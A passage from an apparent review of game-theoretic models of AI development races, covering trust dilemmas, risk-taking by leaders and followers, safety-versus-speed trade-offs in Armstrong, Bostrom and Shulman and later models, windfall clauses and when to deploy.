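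The fear of losing does affect how much each side must trust the other. Suppose winning is worth 100, a disaster is worth −900 and the chance of disaster is 20%. Building against a rival that pauses then has an expected payoff of 80 − 180 = −100, so a mutual pause is an equilibrium. If losing is worth −100, each side should pause once it is about 44% sure that the other will. If losing is worth −1,000, it needs to be about 81% sure. The fear of losing is therefore a good reason to insist on verification, but not to dismiss an agreement that both sides could verify.

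*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also models the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to race if the other races. Its argument depends on racing being extremely dangerous, so it won't persuade anyone who puts the risk of disaster below the threshold.

### The belief that one is the safest winner

A developer may want to win because it thinks its rival would be less careful. Tan calls this extra incentive to win a saviour premium and calculates it as the loss from a disaster multiplied by how much safer the developer thinks it is than its rival. If the loss is 300 and the developer thinks itself 70% safe and its rival 60% safe, the premium is 30. The more such a developer worries about disaster, the more reason it has to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

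Two developers can both hold this belief, though at most one of them can be right. If both act on it, both deploy sooner and have less time for safety research. Tan links this to the unilateralist's curse, in which people acting on their own judgement collectively do more harm than any of them intended.

The comparison can fail even for a developer that is right about its rival, because the result depends on how safe the developer would be after hurrying, and B is much less safe than A. Suppose the rival is certain to cause a disaster if it wins. Under A, the total chance of disaster is 46%, with 6% from the developer's own system and 40% from the rival's. Under B, it is 55%, with 30% from the developer's system and 25% from the rival's. Hurrying lowers the risk from the rival by 15 percentage points but raises the risk from the developer's own system by 24.

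A developer's belief that it is safer than its rivals doesn't justify winning for its own sake. If it wants to win only because it is safer, it should prefer to lose to a safer rival and be glad when an unsafe rival becomes safer. A developer that only wants to maximise its chance of winning has no reason to welcome either outcome.

### Rivalry

Some competitors simply want to beat each other, and nothing in the mathematics makes that irrational. The people who run an AI developer may also have personal reasons to care about rank. *Gambling in Contests with Regret* (Feng and Hobson, 2018) studies contestants who maximise their chance of having the highest return, such as fund managers when only the most successful will receive more money to invest. Its model adds a penalty for anyone who loses by stopping when carrying on could have won. The penalty has exactly the same effect as adding opponents.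 With two contestants and a penalty as large as the prize, each behaves as if it faced two rivals instead of one.

However, a manager's incentives may not match the company's interests. A chief executive who would lose their job by coming second may choose B, while shareholders who would still have a valuable business in second place would prefer A. Any improvement in the odds from racing may also not last, because rivals respond. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a racer's own interest, because it makes opponents more likely to race and increases various risks.

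A developer that seems intent on beating its rivals may also just be maximising its own payoff because it expects a lead to grow. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* notes that earlier scholars usually attributed the disagreement about relative gains to different assumptions about what states want, and uses a simple game to reformulate it. Among AI developers, the two motives would lead to different behaviour if a lead stopped being useful. If developers learned that followers always catch up within a few months, one that fears falling permanently behind would relax, but one that wants to be first for its own sake would go on racing.

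## How much risk leaders and followers take

A developer that has fallen behind can raise its chance of winning by choosing research with a less certain result, even if that research is worse on average. This choice also raises its expected payoff, as long as the rewards for first and second place are fixed and the research options cost the same.

Suppose two developers compare their progress on a fixed date, and whichever has made more wins. Each one's progress follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The leader's has a mean of m1 and a standard deviation of s1, which measures how widely the possible results spread around the mean. The follower's has m2 and s2. If the two results are independent, the leader's margin over the follower also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is m1 − m2. Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is s1² + s2², because uncertainty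 about either result adds to the uncertainty about the gap. The leader wins if the margin is above zero, which has a probability of

Φ((m1 − m2) / √(s1² + s2²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 falls below z. If the leader's standard deviation is 1 and it starts with an average lead of 1, the follower's chance depends on its approach:

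| Follower's approach | Average deficit | Standard deviation | Follower's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable | 1 | 1 | 24% |
| Untried, equally good on average | 1 | 3 | 38% |
| Untried, worse on average | 1.5 | 3 | 32% |

The untried approach would give the follower a better chance of winning than the dependable one unless it lowered expected progress by more than 1.24, a loss that would more than double the follower's deficit. A bad result does the follower little harm because it would probably have lost anyway, and the margin of defeat doesn't matter. But uncertainty alone can never raise its chance of winning above 50%.

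The leader has the opposite incentive. If it tripled its own standard deviation while the follower stayed dependable, the follower's chance of winning would again rise to 38%. But playing safe helps little when the follower is already gambling. If the leader removed all uncertainty from its own work, the follower's chance would fall only from 38% to 37%.

### Copying the follower

A leader can do more by copying its rival. If both developers use the same approach, a weakness in it slows both of them, and a breakthrough helps both. When their results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the margin becomes

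s1² + s2² − 2ρ × s1 × s2

With both standard deviations at 1 and an average lead of 1, the follower's chance of winning is 24% with no correlation, 16% with a correlation of 0.5, and about 1% with a correlation of 0.9.

Aron and Lazear illustrated this in 1990 with a sailing race, which Rtischev retells. Boats that are close together get the same wind, so the leading crew does best to follow the same course as the boat behind, even if it thinks another course is faster. The crew behind should take a different course, even if it expects that course to be slower. In the normal example, a leader that gave up half its lead to copy the follower, reaching a correlation of 0.9, would raise its chance of winning from 76% to 87%.

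Copying can also mean taking more risk. Suppose the follower has chosen the untried approach, with a standard deviation of 3, and the leader's chance of winning has fallen to 62%. If the leader takes up the same approach, its standard deviation also rises to 3, but its chance of winning rises to 77% because the two developers' results have a correlation of 0.9. Aron and Lazear found this pattern in their model of product markets, where a firm that is behind leaves the existing product to develop a risky substitute, which leads the market leader to pursue the substitute too.

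AI followers often copy the leader rather than try something different, as several did after OpenAI's first reasoning model. The sailing example applies only to approaches whose results nobody knows yet. Once a method has worked, a follower can make progress by copying it at little risk, and that may be worth more than being different.

### Races that unfold over time

In a longer race, a developer can change its approach as its position changes. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, gives sufficient conditions under which the leader in an endless race chooses a safe technology and the follower a risky one. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* has a similar result for two firms and two stages of innovation: the follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two paths that take the same effort on average.

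In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, Anderson and Cabral (2004) let players choose how uncertain their progress is but not its average speed. Each player continuously earns income that rises with its lead, but only within limits, so a player far ahead has little more to gain and one far behind has little more to lose. Players who care enough about the future play safe when far enough ahead and gamble when far enough behind. Under a further condition, both gamble when the race is close, so one soon becomes dominant.

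Players may take bets that lose money on average even when no one starts ahead. *Gambling in Contests* (Seel and Strack, 2012) models a casino tournament in which players start with equal stakes, can't see each other's results, and may stop whenever they like. Anyone who goes bankrupt has to stop, and whoever stops with the most money wins a prize. If everyone else stopped at once with 100, a player could keep making fair bets until they had either 101 or nothing. They would reach 101 and win about 99% of the time, so everyone stopping at once can't be an equilibrium.

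When two players each start with 100 and make fair bets, each player's final holding in equilibrium is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200. With ten players, a player's holding can reach 1,000, but half the players finish with less than 2. If one of two players starts with 100 and the other with 50, the weaker one first gambles until it has either 100 or nothing, and goes bankrupt half the time. If it reaches 100, it then plays as the stronger player does, so it wins 25% of the time overall.

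Players lose more when bets are slightly unfavourable than when they are very unfavourable, because they keep betting for longer. In one example, two players each start with 100, and their holdings fluctuate with a standard deviation of 1 per period. Seel and Strack's formula gives an expected loss of 8.6% if the bets lose 0.01 per period on average, and 1.5% if they lose 0.1. Managers who are rewarded only for coming first may therefore cost their shareholders most when the available gambles look almost fair.

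In *Hail Mary Pass*, Liu (2023) adds the option to quit. Two developers pay a running cost to stay in a winner-take-all race, and each chooses between steady progress and a risky alternative. At any moment, only the developer that is ahead can succeed. If both make steady progress, the follower never catches up and its spending is wasted. The follower therefore takes the risky alternative, however poor the average return, until it falls too far behind and quits.

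The follower stays in the race longer if the prize is large compared with the running cost, and quits sooner if the risky alternative is worse. If the alternative is no longer risky, the follower quits as soon as it is behind, as in the model by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues. The developers in Liu's model take their costs into account, so they take risks to raise their expected payoff, not just their chance of winning.

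### When leaders gamble and followers don't

In Liu's model, the leader's choice depends on how much progress the risky alternative yields on average. Suppose steady work yields one unit of progress a year and the risky alternative has a standard deviation of one unit over a year. Suppose also that the leader succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year, the discount rate is 5%, and the prize is worth 25 times the annual cost. If the risky alternative yields an average of one unit a year or less, the leader always chooses steady work. If it yields more than about 1.23 units, the leader always takes the risk because the extra progress justifies it. Between those figures, the leader chooses steady work while the race is close but takes the risk once the follower is near quitting, because success would drive the follower out and failure would still leave the leader well ahead.

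The order of moves can also reverse the usual rule. In Rtischev's betting game, suppose the leader has 100, the follower has 55, and the prize is large enough to outweigh any stake. Each bet has a 30% chance of returning three times the stake and otherwise loses it, for an average loss of 10%. If the follower bets first, it stakes just over 22.5, enough to pass 100 if it wins. The leader then places a tiny bet that keeps it ahead if both bets win, which reduces the follower's chance of finishing ahead from 30% to 21%.

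If the leader has to bet first, it bets 32.5 and the follower bets only about 6.25. If the leader wins its bet, it has 165, which the follower can't beat. If it loses, it has 67.5, still ahead of the follower's 55. The follower can pass the leader only if the leader loses its bet and the follower wins, so the follower's chance is again 21%. Each player would rather bet second. When Rtischev lets them take turns raising their bets, the follower again makes the larger bet.

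A leader with many rivals may also do better by taking more risk, even if it is ahead of each of them on average. Suppose it is ahead by 1 on average and has nine followers, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best of the nine followers' results is usually about 1.5 above their shared mean, so the leader is likely to lose to at least one of them. If the leader's own standard deviation is 1, it wins about 34% of the time. If it is 3, the leader wins about 44% of the time.

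*Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* generally recommends taking as much risk as possible in a weak position and as little as possible in a strong one, but finds that a moderate amount is best in some contests.

A follower that cares about its payoff may do better not to gamble if failure could leave it worse off than second place. In the two-developer example, suppose winning pays 100 and second place pays 50, but a follower whose progress falls more than 2 below its own average goes bankrupt and gets nothing. Choosing the untried approach over the dependable one still raises the follower's chance of winning from 24% to 38%, but it also raises the chance of bankruptcy from 2% to 25% and lowers the expected payoff from about 61 to 56. A follower maximising its expected payoff would therefore choose the dependable approach, though one maximising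 only its chance of winning would still gamble.

### Evidence from sport and the laboratory

Researchers usually see only how a contestant performed and have to guess how much risk the contestant meant to take, but weightlifters announce each weight before they try to lift it. A heavier weight is riskier because it counts for more if the lift succeeds but is more likely to fail. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses these announcements to study 41,550 attempts by 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and the world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. Each athlete has six attempts, so the paper can compare the same athlete at different ranks within one competition.

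Athletes took more risk when they were behind, announcing heavier weights as their rank fell from first to sixth. The announced weights then declined, and below 17th place they didn't differ significantly from the leader's. In the simpler estimates, an athlete announced 0.7 to 0.9 kg more in sixth place than in first. The difference was at least 1.8 kg, about half the average increase from one attempt to the next, once the researchers accounted for how earlier attempts affect both rank and later choices.

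The normal example produces a similar curve. Tripling the follower's standard deviation adds about 14 percentage points to its chance of winning when its deficit is 1 and about 18 when it is 2, but less than a tenth of a point when it is 10. However, weightlifting isn't winner-take-all, because the top three receive medals. Leaders also performed worse for reasons other than caution. An athlete in sixth place was at least 10% more likely to lift a given weight than the same athlete in first, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to pressure.

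They also cite earlier studies in which mutual funds with poor results by mid-year made riskier investments, and losing football teams were more likely to make risky substitutions. But *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* studied professional teams that began the second stage in unequal positions, and found no support for the prediction that those behind would take more risk.

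In the laboratory study *Risk Taking in Winner-Take-All Competition*, one of two unequal players set the level of risk for both. Both players saw that level before deciding how much to invest in winning. Risk can affect a player's odds directly (the "likelihood effect") or by changing how much the players invest (the "effort effect"). Where theory predicted a likelihood effect, participants chose risk and investment much as expected. Support for a reversed likelihood effect was weaker, and it seemed to influence their choice of risk less than the effort effect did.

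People who choose research projects may avoid risk even when taking it would benefit them. In *The Risk of Caution*, Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2020) asked 191 master's students in business and finance to act as head of a company's research division. In each of ten rounds, they ranked four hypothetical projects, each with scores from seven reviewers. Each project's result was drawn at random from a distribution with the same mean and variance as its scores. The top 25% of students in a session received $25 and the top 10% received $100, in addition to the $15 fee that everyone got. An average result earned no prize, so a typical student, like a follower in a race, stood to gain from uncertainty.

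When two projects had the same average score, students chose the less uncertain one 75% of the time. Showing them the variance, which they could already have worked out, made them more cautious, and most would then accept a lower average to avoid uncertainty. They were also cautious when choosing whole portfolios, especially with small budgets. Students who were generally more willing to take risks picked more uncertain projects and earned higher scores.

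These students didn't know their rank, so the experiment can't show whether falling behind would have made them bolder. The prizes were also small and the projects imaginary. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that a company will gamble just because gambling is optimal in a model. Top-heavy prizes do seem to have some effect. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) cites work by Fang and others that found, in theory and by experiment, that more unequal prizes spread contestants' results more widely.

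### Risk to the developer and risk to others

All of this evidence concerns technical risk, which affects only the developer's own progress. Kim and colleagues give the example of the Rainhill Trials of 1829, a contest to find the best locomotive for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway. The winner, Rocket, competed against Cycloped, which ran on horse power and was fairly predictable, and Novelty, which might have achieved unprecedented power or failed spectacularly.

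A developer that skips safety tests, by contrast, passes some of the danger on to others. Skipping tests can improve its chance of winning almost as much as a technical gamble. In the normal example, a follower that gains half a unit of progress by skipping tests raises its chance from 24% to 36%, while switching to an untried approach raises it to 38%. A follower with a promising research gamble therefore has less need to cut safety, unless the untried design is harder to test. If its managers are as cautious about research as Carson and colleagues' students were, it may skip tests instead. Weightlifters' choices can't show whether it would, but an experiment on an AI race has tested whether falling behind leads players to choose unsafe development.

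## Trading safety for speed

In the opening example, a developer could only work carefully or fast. Real developers can skip any number of safety tests, and how many they skip may depend on how close the race is and how much they would mind losing. The best-known model of this choice is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Later models change its assumptions, and some reach opposite conclusions.

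### Capability minus safety

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ. (This μ has nothing to do with the exponent in the lottery rule.) Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its score is

c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' systems pose no danger, because the race is over.

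A team that gives up all safety adds one point to its score. If μ is 0.5, that is enough for the weakest possible team to overtake the strongest. If μ is 4, two teams' capabilities differ by 1.3 points on average, so cutting safety often can't change who wins.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the teams' enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while at 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster, which makes the race winner-take-all. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

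These teams maximise expected payoff. A team that maximised only its chance of winning would always choose a safety level of 0, because any safety lowers its score, and a race between such teams would be certain to end in disaster.

### What each team knows

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, since AI researchers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. All n teams are then in the same position and choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n.

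If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is εes/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its system is now less safe by ε. The expected loss is ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

s = μ/(ne)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The same cap applies to the formulas below.

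Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A stronger team can afford more safety, so a natural guess is that safety is a fixed multiple of capability, s = kc. The most capable team then always wins, and a team with capability c wins with probability (c/μ)^(n−1). Cutting safety by ε helps as much as an extra ε/(1 − k) of capability would, so it raises that probability by a proportion (n − 1)ε/((1 − k)c). Each unit of win probability is worth es, or ekc. The loss is again ε times the chance of winning anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives k = 1/(e(n − 1) + 1), and therefore

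s = c/(e(n − 1) + 1)

If every capability is public, only the top two teams matter. Let the top team lead by Δ and choose safety s. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning would then be worth about that much. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore has no reason to challenge as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the top team chooses exactly that:

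s = Δ/e

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the chance of a disaster. With enmity at 0.5, it is:

| What teams know | μ = 0.5, two teams | μ = 0.5, five teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 78% | 86% | 5% | 4% |
| Every capability | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

### Why more information can lower the risk

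In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because they can't react to being weak or to being in a close race. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' can make the race either safer or more dangerous.

With two teams and μ at 0.5, letting each team see the other's capability lowers the risk from 78% to 67%. A team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses safety of c/1.5, which is at most one third because c can't exceed 0.5. It cuts safety even when it is well ahead, because it doesn't know that it is. A team that can see it leads by 0.25 chooses safety of 0.5.

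At μ = 4 the order reverses, and public capabilities are more dangerous. A winner that knows only its own capability takes risks only if that capability is below 1.5. This requires both teams to be that weak, which happens 14% of the time. If capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever its lead is below 0.5, which happens 23% of the time. Its risks are also larger, averaging about 51%, compared with 33% when it knows only its own capability. For these two teams, the two conditions are equally dangerous when μ is about 1.7.

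The formulas imply that public information is the safer of the two whenever enmity, e, is below 1 and μ is low enough, but it never helps when e is 1. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also find opposing effects, because rivals may learn either that they are far apart or that they are close.

Adding teams also has mixed effects. It makes the race more dangerous when capabilities are unknown or public, unless the race is already completely safe. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams increase the danger at low μ but slightly reduce it at μ = 4, because a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner.

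### When any system can cause the disaster

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that every player builds a version of the technology and that any version can cause a catastrophe, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model only the winning team can do harm. Each player chooses how far to loosen its restrictions, and a catastrophe follows if the least restricted version passes a threshold that nobody knows in advance. Otherwise, the players compete under the lottery rule, with looser restrictions counting as more effort. Every player receives −1 in a catastrophe. If there is none, the losers receive 0 and the winner receives π, which may differ between players.

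In any equilibrium in which nobody randomises, all developers choose equal restrictions, so even a careful developer takes as much risk as its most reckless competitor. A developer that is stricter than its loosest rival makes nobody safer, because only the loosest version affects the risk. It can match that rival and improve its chance of winning without adding any danger. The developer that values winning most has the strongest reason to loosen further, so its preferences alone determine which levels of restriction can last.

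Having no restrictions at all is always an equilibrium, for the same reason. There may also be safer ones, and Polborn gives a formula for the safest when risk rises in proportion to looseness. If N players all value winning at π and decisiveness is µ, the chance of a catastrophe is

1 / (1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)µπ))

If a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, π is 0.1 and the formula gives:

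| Players | Decisiveness 3 | Decisiveness 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

In this example, a developer with no rivals would take no risk. The race is most dangerous with two developers, and each additional competitor makes it safer. If decisiveness is high enough, the only equilibrium is for all developers to drop every restriction, however little they care about winning.

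The two models predict different effects from extra competitors because they differ on who bears the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' race with no information, a team's carelessness harms it only if it wins. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so less likely to be harmed by its own carelessness, while the gain from cutting safety stays the same. In Polborn's race, a careless player risks destroying itself whether or not it would have won, and extra rivals make a small advantage less likely to decide the contest. Which model fits better depends on whether an AI disaster could come from any advanced system or only from the first.

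Both models also assume that developers know the probability of disaster. Polborn uses the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to warn against this assumption. Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, said he would stop if the chance of a bomb destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn argues that the greater danger was a mistake in the calculation. An early hydrogen bomb later exploded with two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had underestimated the effect of one ingredient.

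### Catching up, and making technology safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead always makes the race safer when capabilities are public, because the follower has no hope of winning and the leader can take fewer risks. Followers are more dangerous in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which models two states learning about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a less capable version that it understands better, or wait. The more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that waits long enough learns to deploy safely and is then certain to win, unless its rival has learnt to do so as well.

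Suppose two states are level, and one considers deploying early while the other waits. Let q be the chance that its attempt ends the race, in victory or in disaster, and let d be the chance of disaster. Waiting leaves it with an even chance of losing, which costs e on the paper's scale, where a disaster costs 1. Deploying early is therefore worthwhile if

q × e/2 > d

With q at 0.5, a state would accept a disaster risk of up to 15% if e is 0.6, but only up to 2.5% if e is 0.1.

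A follower has less knowledge, so any version it can build is risky. If enmity is moderate or its version is unlikely to work, the follower waits. If it then catches up, both sides start to deploy, and the risk rises. But if enmity is high and its version has a good chance of working, the follower deploys at once. In that case, catching up would reduce the danger, because the follower could deploy an equally capable version that it understood better. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a race in which runners far behind give up, runners level with the leader have a fair chance, and runners slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting a corner.

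Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and the older version has a 5% risk of disaster. When the newest version's risk is 22%, two states that are level in the race prefer the older one, and the total chance of a disaster before the race ends is about 9%. If research lowers the newest version's risk to 19%, both states switch to it, and the total rises to about 20%. The total falls below 9% again only when the newest version's risk is down to about 8%.

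This example involves only two versions, so behaviour changes abruptly at a threshold. Developers that could choose from many versions might respond more gradually. Even so, the example gives reason to doubt that a safety improvement will reduce danger by as much as it would if nobody changed their plans. Stafford and colleagues add that the perverse effect is less likely when enmity is high, because rivals are then more willing to deploy the newest version anyway. In their model, however, reducing enmity never increases the risk.

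### Many rounds of safe or unsafe work

The models so far assume that developers calculate their best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead lets strategies spread by imitation. Simulated players race in pairs over many rounds and tend to copy the strategies of players who earn more. Some always work safely, some never do, and some begin safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Unsafe work is faster, but it can lead to a setback in which the player loses everything it has earned.

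Suppose the prize at the end is much larger than anything players earn along the way. Unsafe work is v times as fast as safe work, and a player that always works unsafely suffers a setback with probability p. Two safe players share the prize. Two unsafe players also share it and get it v times sooner, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Everyone being safe is therefore better for the players as a group if (1 − p)v is less than 1, or

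p > 1 − 1/v

What spreads is a different matter. Against a safe rival, an unsafe player takes the whole prize. If a player is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival, safe work earns more only if

p > 1 − 1/(3v)

When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, safe work spreads on its own. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe work takes over, even though players would all earn more if everyone worked safely. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation is needed only in this middle range, and that below 33% it would make players worse off.

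The conclusion about low risks covers only the racers, because welfare in this model means their average payoff. Han and colleagues found the same thresholds when a setback also hurts the other racers, but harm to people outside the race would justify caution at lower risks.

The incentives change if the race is so long that income along the way matters more than the prize. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) gives payoffs for this case. Suppose each round's market is worth 4, safe work costs 1, and customers find out about unsafe work half the time and refuse to buy. Safe work then does better against a mix of safe and unsafe players at any level of risk, even though, when the risk is below a third, players would earn more if all were unsafe than if all were safe. An AI developer that lives on revenue from its current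 products has less reason to cut safety than one that depends entirely on a final breakthrough, at least if its customers can tell safe work from unsafe work.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also changed who competes with whom in their simulations. Unsafe work stayed about as common when players were arranged on a grid and raced only their neighbours, but it became much less common in networks where a few players had many rivals and most had only a few. Such networks may resemble real markets, in which some companies compete in many areas and others in one. The result suggests that regulators could influence a whole industry through a few well-connected firms, but the simulations assume that firms copy their successful competitors.

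### Prisoner's dilemma, chicken or coordination

Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, as people often say, depends on how four payoffs compare. Suppose two developers can each pause or race. In a prisoner's dilemma like the opening example, each races regardless of what the other does. If racing is better against a pausing rival but pausing is better against a racing one, the game is chicken. If each prefers to match the other's choice, it is a coordination game.

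The same developers can be in any of these games, depending on how great the danger is. In the earlier example, winning is worth 100, losing −100, and a disaster −900. If both developers pause, nobody builds the system and each gets 0. If both race, they are equally likely to win.

| Disaster risk if one races | Disaster risk if both race | Race alone | Both race | Pause while rival races | Game |
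|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 50 | −45 | −140 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 20% | −100 | −180 | −260 | Coordination |
| 5% | 20% | 50 | −180 | −140 | Chicken |
| 20% | 36% | −100 | −324 | −260 | Both pause |

In the first two rows, a second racer doesn't add to the danger. A developer whose rival is racing would therefore rather race too, because pausing would give up its chance of winning without reducing the risk of disaster. This rules out a game of Chicken, which becomes possible if two developers hurry more than one would, as in the third row. In the last row, each developer's system has an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster even if it comes second, so joining the race adds to a developer's own danger, and pausing is best whatever the rival does.

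Han and colleagues' race also becomes a different game as the risk of a setback rises. When the final prize dominates and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if the risk is between 33% and 67%, and a coordination game above that. Unsafe work still spreads until the risk reaches 78%, because a player that is unsure what its rival will do has more to lose by being safe.

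In Roussel and colleagues' model, described earlier, two evenly matched countries can face a coordination game but never chicken. This changes when one country is ahead. Suppose the winner takes everything and the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. If the loss from a disaster is less than about 1.4 times the gain from a safe win, both countries race. If it is more than about 3.6 times the gain, both pause. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races, which raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

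Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. The leader tolerates it because it still wins 62% of the time and its own system is completely safe. Evenly matched countries were certain to pause only above 8.9 times, so in this model a clear lead makes a guaranteed pause easier to achieve. Roussel and colleagues expect that a third option, continuing more carefully, might be best under some conditions.

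*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, models two countries that choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. The prisoner's dilemma arises when the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risk of accelerating. Both countries then accelerate, and may get stuck in a race that both would prefer to leave. When the perceived risk is greater than the advantage, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

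Some of the disagreement is about what restraint would achieve. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will certainly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), so a country can make it safer but can't prevent it. Roussel and colleagues also assume that somebody wins, even when both countries pause. In the table above, a mutual pause means that nobody builds the system. Two people could therefore agree on every risk but disagree about which game the developers are playing, because one thinks AGI is inevitable and the other thinks it is avoidable.

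Which game developers are playing affects what an agreement between them needs. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would break the agreement if it could, so the agreement needs penalties or repeated dealings. In a coordination game, verification may be enough. In chicken, a side may get its way by convincing its rival that it will race no matter what, so threatening to race could be more useful than promising not to.

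### Sharing the prize

If the fear of losing drives developers to cut safety, one remedy is to make losing less bad. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, in which AI developers commit in advance to donate a large part of any extraordinary profits to good causes. Their main aim was fairness. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model to test whether it would also make the race safer.

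The winner donates a share τ of the prize. Winners and losers value the donated part equally, so only the rest is worth racing for. If a firm values each unit donated at 1 − d, where a unit it keeps is worth 1, the clause has the same effect on behaviour as reducing enmity from e to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

Suppose two firms will learn each other's capabilities during the race, with μ = 2, e = 0.5 and d = 0.2. They decide whether to sign before they know who is ahead.

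| Share donated | Effective enmity | Disaster risk | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 0.28 | 13% | 0.67 |
| All | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

Both firms do better by giving away the entire prize. They lose some value by donating, but they no longer risk a disaster and no longer mind losing. They would sign the clause as long as d was below about 0.42. In a more dangerous race, with μ at 0.5, they expect so little without the clause that they would sign even if they valued a donated unit at little more than a quarter of one they kept.

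Firms can also sign after the leader is known. If the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.5, donating about 56% of the prize is enough to make it choose complete safety, and its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.89.

A leader that is far ahead has less to gain from the clause. Bova and colleagues argue that firms which signed early would have no incentive to leave once they learnt their positions. Yet by the paper's own condition, a leader that has promised the whole prize, as in the example above, would prefer no clause if its safety level would have been above 0.8 anyway, which happens in about 64% of races. The clause is still attractive beforehand because it helps so much in close races.

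Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with transformative AI may be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it, so it might escape its commitment to share the prize. Their clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, which stops firms from leaving the commitment to others but lets a single refusal block the agreement. The prize also has to be something a winner can give away. Profits are easy to donate, but a military advantage or control over a powerful system may not be.

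The remedy also depends on developers caring about payoffs. A developer that cares only about winning would sign the clause if signing didn't affect its chance of winning. It would then cut just as much safety as before, because the donation comes only after the race.

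## When to deploy, and to whom

A developer with a working system can deploy it at once or keep testing it, which may reveal a danger before the system harms anyone. The developer can also offer the system to everyone, to a few selected users, or only to its own staff. A wider release can bring in more revenue from customers, but it can also make it easier for rivals to copy the system and for criminals to misuse it.

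### The value of waiting

Waiting is worthwhile if a developer will learn something from it and can still change its plans. In the two-period model of Choi and colleagues, a system is unsafe with probability λ. A developer without rivals earns 1 in each period from a safe system. If it deploys an unsafe one, it loses L in that period and then withdraws the system. Deployment reveals for certain whether the system is safe. A developer that waits can instead run tests in the first period. These tests never flag a safe system, but they catch an unsafe one only with probability β.

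If both periods count equally, the developer's expected payoffs are:

deploy at once: 2(1 − λ) − λL

test first: (1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L

Suppose a safe system earns 100 in each of two periods, an unsafe one costs 200 in total, and the chance that the system is unsafe is 40%. Deploying at once has an expected payoff of 120 − 80 = 40. Testing first gives up one period's earnings but avoids the losses from any unsafe system the tests catch. Its expected payoff is 60 if the tests are perfect and 20 if they catch half of unsafe systems. The developer should wait if its tests catch more than 75%. If the chance of an unsafe system were below a third, the developer should deploy at once however good its tests were, because it would expect a profit even in the first period.

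Early deployment performs this well only because the developer can withdraw an unsafe system. If the harm continued into the second period, deploying immediately would lose 40 on average.

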